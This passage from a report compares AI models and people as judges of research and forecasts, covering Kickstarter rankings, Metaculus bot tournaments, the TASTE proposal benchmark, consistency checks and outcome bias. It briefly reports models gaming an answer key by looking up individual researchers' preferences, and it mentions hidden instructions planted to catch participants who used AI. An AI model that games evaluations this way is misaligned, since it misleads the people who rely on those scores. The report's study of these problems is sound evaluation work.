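Nineteen models each compared every project with every other, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The 346 human participants, recruited online, were employed adults with managerial experience who said they had evaluated business alternatives before. Each made three comparisons, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three people with MBA training and experience in fields such as investment banking also ranked the whole set, working on camera from printed sheets without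 using any technology.

The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the real one using *rank correlation*, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

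The paper is still a draft, and its introduction gives roughly 60% for the best human, while its results section gives 67%. Only the 67% fits a correlation of 0.45.

The gap between Gemini and the managers is large and unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Gemini's lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), although Csaszar and colleagues call the differences statistically significant in their introduction. The 30 projects make 435 pairs, but those pairs are far from independent. If one project unexpectedly raises a large sum, the right answer changes in up to 29 pairs. The researchers therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling projects rather than pairs.

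The best model was also picked from 19 after the results came in, which makes its score somewhat too high. But most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the overall result doesn't depend on a single model's score. Luck probably affected the exact order of the models. A small version of Google's Gemma model beat one nearly seven times its size, and the Claude models ranked near the bottom among the models, although they were among the strongest on most other tests.

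Both kinds of judge read the same summaries, but other conditions were less equal. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, and it may have emphasised details that language models can easily use. The investors had to rank 30 projects at once, while each model compared hundreds of pairs, and the researchers added up the results. Csaszar and colleagues say that this method gives more stable rankings than asking a model for the whole order. The difference in method may have widened the gap between the models and the investors. The managers compared pairs as the models did, so the method doesn't explain their low score.

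Even a prospective test can leak information about the outcome. The researchers picked the projects closest to their deadlines, so much of the money may already have been pledged, and the running totals were on Kickstarter for anyone who could identify the projects. Leaving out the names made them hard to identify, and in a pilot, reasonable Google searches rarely found the original page. The researchers also hid instructions in the descriptions that only an AI was likely to follow, and excluded people who appeared to have used one. A test that starts on the day fundraising opens would be safer, but the test-maker would have to wait longer for the results.

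The managers' result is the most useful part of the study for non-specialists. The managers were not experts in the products and did little better than chance, while several models did much better with the same information. It is unclear how far this extends to plant virology. Models have read an enormous amount about what people like to buy, so they may be better at predicting how the public will respond to a product than how a plant will respond to a virus.

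### Tests that never stop

A single prospective test covers only the models available at the time. ForecastBench and Metaculus run their tests continuously, replacing settled questions with new ones.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, contains only questions about events that have not yet happened. Its human baseline includes *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events in many fields. They usually aren't experts in the subject of the question, so they are closer to the non-specialists in the virology test than BrainBench's neuroscientists are. In the first published results, they clearly beat the best model. By July 2026 that lead had gone. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. Its author works with Preseen,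 a company that builds forecasting bots. The finding doesn't prove that AI systems and skilled human forecasters are equally good.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A bot here is a program that researches a question, often with several language models, and submits a probability. Both teams forecast the same questions, and the professionals' answers stay hidden so that no bot can copy them. For a yes/no question, the score comes to

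100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the professionals give 80% to an event that then happens and the bots give 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or −13. Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages so far. The last column converts them into an easier form, as if every question were yes/no.

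| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for professionals | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 70% |

In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.9 to +2.4. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals had higher individual scores than every bot, compared with four of the ten in summer.

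These results come from carefully built systems, so they probably overstate how well a person would do with an ordinary chatbot. The choice of bots also matters. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. The professionals are much better forecasters than most people, so a bot team that nearly equals them would very probably beat a typical schoolteacher on questions like these, though the tournament didn't test schoolteachers.

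### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest that anyone can enter and that ranks people and bots together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. During the summer season, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win.

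A bot won on 5 September 2026, the first victory by an AI, according to Hindustan Times. Other bots came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. The winning bot's developer worked alone and spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

Winning one contest with hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions is weak evidence of who forecasts best, since a top score is partly luck. Only two of the ten highest-placed people in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. The contest also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which helps bots because they can update their forecasts day and night, while most human entrants have jobs.

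A bot's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But most of those people answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters, the bot also came 33rd, which put it in the bottom half. Comparing two fixed teams on shared questions is a better test, because everyone has to answer the same set.

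### What waiting costs

A prospective test takes so long that the model may be obsolete before anyone can score its predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro made its Kickstarter predictions in November 2025, and the draft paper appeared the following February. By May, according to Astral Codex Ten, the leading model was Gemini 3.1. Metaculus opened its spring tournament on 7 January 2026 and published the analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), on 2 September. Over the preceding year, the bots had gone from a heavy defeat to near parity, so a funder who relied on the 2025 result in 2026 would have badly underrated them.

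The test-maker can reduce this problem by repeating the test on newer models with the same method, as Metaculus does with a set of its own bots that all use the same prompt. If the test-maker also saves the web pages that were available on the day the judges answered, a newer model can later take the same test from the same material. The result counts as prospective only if the newer model also answers before the outcomes occur. Otherwise the test is retrospective, and the test-maker has to check what the model could have learned in training.

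Impatience also leads test-makers to choose events that will be settled within a few months, and those are often not the ones people most need help with. Hindustan Times notes that the Cup's four-month horizon doesn't test forecasts over several years, which matter to many institutions. In a test by Astral Codex Ten, two forecasting bots gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and no one can score them for 14 years.

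Skill on short questions may not carry over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if someone takes a particular step. A funder's questions are often conditional, because an experiment happens only if somebody pays for it. If the funder turns the proposal down, the question may never have an answer.

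Even within a single test, the first results can mislead. Suppose the virology questions were about 40 year-long experiments, 20 of which will succeed. An experiment fails as soon as its plants die, but succeeds only if they are still alive at the end. After six months, perhaps ten experiments have failed and none has succeeded. A judge who predicted failure every time would have a perfect score on the questions settled by then, but would score 50% at the end of the year. The test-maker should therefore score all the questions on a date fixed in advance, by which every experiment should have finished, and report any that have not.

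The last drawback is that one event can decide many questions. If a heatwave ruins a greenhouse that houses 12 of the experiments, a judge who generally prefers hardier plants may get 12 answers right for one reason. The previous section's correction for questions that share a source applies here too, but the test-maker may not know beforehand which questions will be connected.

Connected questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts that all depend on an election with two equally likely winners. A judge who answers 50% to every question will have a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A judge who bets on one candidate and answers every question with 90% confidence accordingly will score 0.01 if that candidate wins and 0.81 otherwise. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but half the time the gambler will look almost perfect. In a contest with many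 entrants, some gamblers will always be near the top. The test-maker can guard against this by spreading the questions across unrelated events and checking whether the result changes when all the questions that depended on any one event are left out.

### Locking both answers on the same day

When one judge answers a week after the other, a new paper or news report may give the later one an advantage. The test-maker can prevent this by having both answer on the same day. A schoolteacher can judge 40 pairs in a day with breaks. A test with hundreds of people may need a short window instead, as in the Kickstarter study. For the virology test, the procedure could be:

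1. Collect proposals for experiments that have started or are about to start, from as many laboratories as possible. Ask each laboratory to confirm that it has no results yet, including partial ones, and when it expects to finish.
2. Write down what will count as success for each experiment, who will decide, and the date for scoring. Since nobody knows yet which proposals will succeed, pair them by topic and difficulty. Set the rule now for pairs in which both succeed or both fail, for example leaving them out of the count of correct picks.
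3. Prepare one packet of proposals, instructions and any background pages, and save a copy. If the judges may search the web, give both the same access and keep a record of what they open.
4. Record the model's exact version and settings, and test the instructions on other pairs.
5. On the chosen day, have the teacher and the model answer separately. Each gives a pick and a probability for every pair, and neither sees the other's answers or any forecasts from other people.
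6. Save the original answers, including any mistakes in format, before looking at how they compare. Put them in a public archive that records the time. To keep the laboratories from seeing the predictions, publish only a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered it, and release the file itself after scoring.
7. Ask someone who hasn't seen the predictions to record the outcomes. Keep a note of delays, cancellations and events that affected several experiments.
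8. Score both sets of answers on the date set in step 2. If a newer model has appeared by then, test it on the next batch of experiments.

If a test-maker can't find enough unfinished experiments at once, they can lock a batch of ten pairs every month, with both judges answering each batch on the same day. The first results will arrive while later batches are still open, so the test-maker should keep all results from both judges until the last batch is locked.

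## Scoring judgements that no outcome will settle

A funder who pays for only one of two virology experiments will never learn what the other would have found. Some questions have no outcome at all, such as which of two proposals is more original. A test-maker can wait for a forecast to resolve, but needs a substitute for the outcome to score answers to questions like these.

Test-makers can compare the judges' answers with those of experts, ask the judges to predict an expert's later verdict, or check whether a judge's own answers are consistent with each other. A judge can do well on any of these tests and still be wrong.

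### Agreement with experts

Suppose a panel of virologists picks the better proposal in each pair, and their picks become the answer key. A judge's score is then the share of pairs on which it agrees with the panel. If the panel is right on a share q of the pairs and the judge on a share a, and their errors are unrelated, the expected score is

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

because with two options they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the panel is right 75% of the time, a judge who is right 70% of the time will score 60%, and one who is right 90% of the time will score only 70%. A judge who imitates the panel perfectly will score 100% while being right 75% of the time. The proxy key therefore ranks the imitator above a judge who is better than the experts.

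Experts may also be far less reliable than 75%. In Wen and colleagues' test, which did have outcomes, the majority of five researchers picked the better-performing idea in 48.9% of pairs, so an answer key made from their votes would have been no better than chance.

### How TASTE built its key

*TASTE* shows how hard it can be to get experts to agree. Anthropic's team had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted 93 proposals written by researchers. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

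The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of researchers outside their discussion.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 77% |

The last row describes the final 92 pairs, chosen so that no proposal appears in more than ten of them. Discussion and confidence helped only in combination. Agreement was 49% across all preferences after discussion, and 59% across strongly confident preferences before discussion. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points. The team also tested the filters on the same judgements that went into the key, so the 77% may be slightly too high.

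Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but two researchers who come to agree about how well an untried technique will work may both be wrong.

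### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 matched the key on 60% of pairs, the highest of any model, and the weakest model matched it on about 41%. The intervals are roughly ten points either way, so the order of the models means little, and even Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from guessing.

Part of the shortfall came from the models dwelling on how well a proposal answered the question it came from, which the instructions had told both people and models not to do. When the team hid the question, the models' agreement with the key rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs.

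One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences in the key, so scoring well partly depends on guessing that person's taste. When the team showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked up which techniques particular researchers liked and chose accordingly. That could raise a model's score without making it better at recognising good research.

The researchers also discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. A single expert reading alone would probably score below their 77%.

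The answer key records the preferences of AI safety researchers, so the scores of 60% and 77% don't measure how often a judge picks research that works. If laypeople took the same test, their score would show how well they can guess those preferences.

### Why the human figure is 77% or 83%

The two proposals in a pair often answered different questions, and in many of those pairs no researcher outside the discussion had scored both. To include as many pairs as possible, the team randomly picked one outside researcher's score for each proposal and treated the higher score as a preference. Seven pairs tied, and agreement on the other 85 was 77%.

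That method can show disagreement where there is none. Suppose a strict researcher scores proposal A at 3 and B at 1, and a generous one scores A at 5 and B at 4. Both prefer A. But if the draw pairs the strict researcher's 3 for A with the generous researcher's 4 for B, B appears to win. The team therefore thinks 77% is a slight underestimate.

The 83% comes from pairs in which one outside researcher had scored both proposals. This removes the problem but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Since the estimates cover different pairs, the six-point difference may not come entirely from the method. Each estimate also has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The 77% also depends on which pairs the team removed to stop a few proposals from dominating. Other ways of removing pairs gave results from 70% to 82%.

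### Choosing between finished answers

Experts can also compare answers directly, without first agreeing on an answer key. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 American professors of contract law write the kind of questions that first-year students ask. The team selected 40, and each professor answered ten that they had not written. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM had access to the course textbook.

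The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing which of two answers, neither of them their own, they would rather give a student. When one answer came from a professor and the other from a model, they chose the model's 75.33% of the time, and all 16 professors preferred the models' answers overall. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

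The professors aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less, without research, as they might when a student drops in. The result therefore doesn't show how the models compare with a professor's best work. The team told the models to keep their answers about as long as a professor's, but longer answers still tended to win. Differences in length and style explained only part of the models' lead.

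Nobody marked the answers against the law, so a model could win this contest with confident answers that misstate rules, provided the professors missed the mistakes. Salinas and colleagues reply that the professors agreed with each other more than a shared liking for the models would explain, which suggests a common professional standard. Even a common standard could contain a mistake, and a rough calculation makes it less clear that the professors had one. Two professors who each chose Gemini 76% of the time, and otherwise had nothing in common, would agree on 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). Actual agreement was about 77% on policy questions but only 65% to 68% on the other kinds.

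The humans here were all experts, but the format would suit laypeople. The schoolteacher and the model could each write a short recommendation for every pair of virology proposals, and virologists could compare them blind. The test-maker wouldn't need to know any virology. The main difficulty is that virologists might recognise the teacher's recommendations by their non-technical wording and mark them down for it.

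### When a model may replace an expert

Expert time is expensive, so Salinas and colleagues used a model, Llama-4 Maverick, to compare the answers of nine further AI systems. They first checked that it matched the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor did. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a stricter rule for deciding when a model can take over from human experts or other annotators. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 questions that all of them have answered:

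1. Leave out one person. On each question, measure how well the model agrees with the remaining people, and how well the person left out agrees with them.
2. Calculate the share of questions on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the model being cheaper.
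4. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three virologists judge 60 pairs. The model does at least as well as the first virologist on 50 pairs, and she does at least as well as the model on 51. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.13 and the model doesn't win, though the two are almost level. With ε at 0.2, the p-value falls below 0.01 and the model wins. The test-maker should therefore choose ε before seeing any answers.

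Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten sets of data, and commercial models such as GPT-4o passed on eight. The same steps would work for testing the schoolteacher instead of a model. But the test is designed for cases where no true answers are available, so it relies on the group's collective view instead. This means a model can pass while making the same mistakes as the virologists, and it scores lower when it is right and all three of them are wrong.

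The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, a plan to compare AI and expert reviews of economics and policy papers, acknowledges that expert reviews don't settle how good a paper is. In one early comparison, the experts placed a paper at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th, and the ratings can't show which was more accurate. The Unjournal partly addresses this by concentrating on criticisms that several reviewers made, particularly those that the paper's authors accepted. This gives a more reliable answer key, but it leaves out any flaw that only one reviewer noticed.

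### Predicting a later verdict

A test-maker can ask a judge to predict what someone will conclude after studying the question properly, instead of comparing the judge with what experts think now. The score is the distance between the prediction and that later conclusion.

A 2019 experiment on Foretold, a prediction website, tried this with claims about the Industrial Revolution. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, took ten claims from a history book, such as that Britain's laws had favoured industry more than those of continental Europe, and quickly estimated how likely each was to be true. Nineteen people with an interest in forecasting then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research per claim. After they finished, she researched eight of the claims, chosen at random.

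Their combined forecasts scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Her own quick estimates and the forecasts of a group of paid online workers both scored about as badly as giving that event a 5% chance. The organisers added the online workers afterwards, gave them less time and didn't tell them who would judge the claims, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the workers' ability.

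Before settling on her verdicts, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their numbers and opinions removed. This probably improved her research, but it also gave the forecasters some influence over the answer key. In a test of judgement, the evaluator should not see anything the participants wrote.

A judge can also score well by knowing the evaluator rather than the subject. Someone who knows that Van Nostrand distrusts sweeping historical claims can predict her low verdicts without knowing any history. If she is wrong, a judge who predicts her mistake still gets full marks. A language model may have this advantage, since its training text could include an evaluator's published work. Collecting two probabilities for each question helps, one for what the evaluator will conclude and one for what the judge believes. A judge who predicts her verdicts accurately but often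 disagrees with them may know something she doesn't.

### Settling a random sample

The forecasters didn't know which claims Van Nostrand would research, so they had reason to take care over all of them. The same approach can make a large set of questions practical to score. Suppose the virology test-maker has 400 pairs, and a virologist needs three hours to judge each. Judging them all would take 1,200 hours. If both judges answer all 400, and the test-maker then draws 40 at random for the virologist, the work falls to 120 hours.

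Because the draw is random, a judge's score on the 40 pairs is a fair estimate of its score on all 400. If the model matches 28 of the 40 verdicts, the estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That margin depends almost entirely on how many pairs the virologist settles, so the other 360 do little to narrow it. They do make the result apply to a wider set of questions, and they stop the judges from concentrating on a few.

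A test-maker who only wants to know which judge is better can use the virologist's time more efficiently by drawing only from pairs on which the teacher and the model disagree, since only those affect the gap between them. At the earlier rate of 35%, 400 pairs contain 140 disagreements, enough to supply all 40 pairs for the test. A draw of 40 from the full set would include only about 14. For a statistically significant result, the model would have to win 27 of the 40 disagreements, equivalent to a lead of about 12 points across all pairs. In the original 40-pair test, a lead below 25 points would not have been significant. But disagreements alone don't show how accurate either judge is.

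The judges must commit to their answers before the draw. The virologist also has to give a verdict on every pair drawn, because dropping the hard ones would skew the random sample toward easy questions. The 2019 experiment barely tested whether the method works when Van Nostrand settles only a few claims out of hundreds, because she settled eight out of ten.

### Predicting other forecasters

For some questions, no expert can reach a reliable verdict even later. For example, nobody will ever observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy that the government didn't adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to forecast carefully, the best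 strategy is to work out the most likely answer.

They first tried this on questions that did have outcomes, randomly assigning people to different kinds of scoring. People under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a third group that didn't expect to be scored. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results promising but argues that the study came closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. This produced a ranking of the policies, but there was no outcome to check it against, so the study shows only that the method is practical.

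Karger and colleagues explain how people could win the prize with a bad answer. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win only if all three give the same number, so if everyone says zero, nobody gains by changing their answer. The remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be thorough, because they must then do the work to match that person's answer.

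Private information causes a different problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in a little-known language has a reason to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Large groups whose members share what they find are less likely to miss such an article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Neither remedy deals with beliefs that both groups share. This matters especially for language models, since in Kohli's experiment nine of them counted for only about two independent votes. A model scored on how well it predicts other models would do well partly because they resemble it. To compare a person with a model, the test-maker should score both against the same human panel, though the winner may just have a better knowledge of how such panels think.

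### Checking whether answers fit together

The last substitute, checking whether a judge's answers are consistent, needs no experts. Suppose a judge says there is a 60% chance that an experiment will succeed and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they come to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. Anyone can see this without knowing virology or waiting for the result.

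A judge who trusted both numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the experiment succeeds and 55 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The judge would then have spent $1.15 for a guaranteed return of $1. Lowering both probabilities by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, would improve their average Brier score by about 0.006 whether or not the experiment succeeded.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the idea to find mistakes in systems whose answers people cannot easily mark. A chess program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

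Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn such failures into a score. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability r, the score is

−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − r)) + √((1 − p) × r))

The inconsistency score is zero when the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. For 60% and 55%, it is 0.023, more than twice the failure threshold of 0.01. The threshold allows for small variations, such as a model answering 48% one time and 50% the next. Nine other checks cover more complicated relations. For example, the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens.

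These checks can favor a person over a model. A teacher who remembers answering 60% will say 40% when asked the opposite question, while a model that gets each question in a new session can't see its earlier answer. The test-maker can reduce this advantage by asking the teacher related questions on separate days and in different words.

### Why passing does not show accuracy

Checking a judge's answers for consistency only rules out combinations that cannot all be right. A judge who gives an experiment a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is consistent, but gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81 if the experiment fails. A judge who answers 50% to every question has no skill, but would still satisfy seven of the ten consistency rules used by Paleka and colleagues.

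Corrada-Emmanuel's work on disagreeing experts shows that agreement between judges has the same limit. But it also gives an example in which the answers alone prove that a judge did badly. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and called each pair a win for the first reply, a win for the second or a tie. One grader called ten ties and the other three. Whatever the correct answers were, at least one grader must have been right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three kinds of pair. The calculation can't show which grader this was, or that either one was good.

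Consistency has some connection with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasting systems on questions with known answers, and the more consistent systems tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for checks on conditional probabilities, but some other checks were almost uninformative. *TASTE* found something similar when models were shown the same two proposals in reverse order. Their probabilities moved by up to 25 points, and the models whose probabilities moved most tended to match the key least.

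Making a judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate, despite these correlations. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to be consistent with its answers to related questions. It improved on the checks they had designed it to pass, but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A developer who trains a model to pass consistency checks may therefore make those checks useless for judging its accuracy.

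The correlations also come from questions settled within months. Paleka and colleagues expect the correlations to hold over longer periods, and have published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, when researchers will be able to test this.

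## Whether the reasons can be checked

Consistency checks compare a judge's answers with each other. A test-maker can also ask a judge to explain an answer, and then look for mistakes in the explanation.

Pair 12 of the virology test shows what this adds. Proposal A predicts that fine netting will at least halve infections with a tomato virus carried by whiteflies. Proposal B predicts that a single spray will protect most of a cucumber crop from a different virus for 60 days. It reports a pilot in which 18 of 24 sprayed plants were still healthy after 20 days. A succeeds and B fails. Here are four answers a judge might have given:

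| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A (right) | Netting blocks the insects that spread the virus, and B has to work three times as long as it did in its pilot. | B's pilot protected only 18 of 42 plants. |
| Picks B (wrong) | B's pilot protected three-quarters of the plants, and A has no pilot. | B uses newer science, so it will work better. |

Reasons are sound if their factual claims are true and make the chosen proposal more likely to succeed. A judge can have sound reasons and still pick a proposal that fails, as the judge who trusted B's pilot did. The judge who carelessly misread 24 as 42 was lucky to pick one that succeeded.

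If the test-maker scores only verdicts, both answers that pick A get full marks. Suppose a judge has sound reasons on 20 of the 40 pairs and gets 16 of them right, then guesses on the other 20 and gets 10 right. Of the judge's 26 correct picks, 10 (38%) were luck. A larger test would measure this judge's accuracy more precisely, but it still wouldn't separate the lucky picks from the reasoned ones. The difference matters when conditions change. Another judge might also score 26 by always choosing the more modest proposal, but would do worse next year if every laboratory started writing modestly.

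Scoring only the reasons rewards fluency. A grader who knows no virology can't tell whether a claim about whiteflies is true, so the better-written explanation tends to score higher. This favours the model, which can write confident technical prose on almost any subject. Using another model as the grader doesn't solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley found that four models still favoured impossible statistics with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

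### Outcome bias

Even a virologist may mark the reasons unfairly after learning that A succeeded. This would be *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision's quality by its result, even when the result gives no further information about that quality.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across seven such comparisons, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

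Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they remembered and repeated their first rating, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people, who each saw only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, though the interval is wide (0.21 to 1.08). Telling graders to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough, and the test-maker should hide it from them. This is easy in a prospective test, because the graders can finish before the results exist.

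Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient with no other information about a surgeon can reasonably take failed operations into account. Graders in the virology test can read everything the judges read, so they have little need for such evidence. The results may still show that a factual claim in an explanation was false, and graders can record that separately after the test-maker has locked their first marks.

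### What a non-expert can check

A test-maker who knows no virology can still catch many mistakes. The misread pilot in pair 12 takes a minute to find, because the answer gives 42 plants where the proposal has 24. Software can compare every quotation with the original text, as in the hidden-story debates. If an answer cites an article, someone has to confirm that the article exists and supports the claim. They should also read the text around each quotation, since an accurate quotation can mislead if the next sentence qualifies it.

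Arithmetic is just as easy to check. Eighteen of 24 plants is 75%. An answer that says 70% of the 24 plants stayed healthy must be wrong, because 16 plants would be 67% and 17 would be 71%.

The test-maker can check whether the verdict follows from the reasons by removing it and asking several people which proposal the reasons favour. If they split evenly, the reasons probably don't support the verdict. The test-maker can also check whether a reason would fit the other proposal equally well. For example, "The team has planned the experiment carefully" could support either.

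The remaining check is to change the proposal and see whether the judge's decision changes. If a model's stated reason for choosing B is the pilot, the test-maker can delete the pilot and ask again. The test-maker can also add a detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's decision, its new explanation should mention the secrecy.

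Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had been misleading it. They repeated each question 30 times because a model's answers vary. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

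They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from a conversation whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Tools that read the other model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. A test-maker who can run the edit has little reason to rely on such predictions.

In the virology test, suppose the model picks B in 27 of 30 runs when the proposal mentions the pilot and in 12 of 30 when that text is deleted. The pilot clearly mattered. If the model still picks B in 26 of 30 runs after the deletion, either the pilot didn't matter or another reason was enough by itself, and deleting both reasons would help to show which. Deleting text also shortens the proposal, so the test-maker should also test the effect of deleting an unimportant sentence of the same length.

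The teacher would remember the first version, so the test-maker has to give each version to a different group of people. The results show what influences people like the teacher, but they don't show what influenced her in particular.

### What needs an expert

None of these checks shows whether the netting is fine enough to stop whiteflies, or whether sunlight breaks down the spray. They are even less likely to reveal that an explanation has left out the one fact a virologist would look at first. An expert has to judge these points, but doesn't need to read every answer. An audit could run like this:

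1. After both judges have locked their answers, draw 20 of the 40 pairs at random and take both judges' answers to each.
2. Remove the judges' names and anything that reveals the outcome. Ask an assistant to rewrite each explanation as a plain list of claims, so that style doesn't give away the author, and have a second person check that the meaning hasn't changed.
3. Add a few explanations containing errors that another virologist has planted, to see whether the auditors find them.
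4. Have two virologists work separately. They mark each claim true, false or uncertain, note any important omission, and decide whether the reasons are sound under a definition written beforehand.
5. Report how often the two agreed, and let a third virologist settle the rest.
6. Ask the auditors to guess which answers came from the model. If they do much better than chance, the disguise has failed.
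7. Once the outcomes are known, sort the answers into the four combinations in the table above.

Checking the 40 real answers at 15 minutes each would take the first two virologists 20 hours in total. The result would still be imprecise. If they found sound reasons in 14 of the model's 20 answers, the Wilson interval would run from 48% to 85%. The audit can therefore show that a judge is mostly lucky, but it can't detect a small difference between two judges.

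The sample drawn for audit has to include both right and wrong verdicts, so that auditors can find correct answers reached by luck as well as good reasoning that led to wrong verdicts.

### When checking increases confidence in wrong answers

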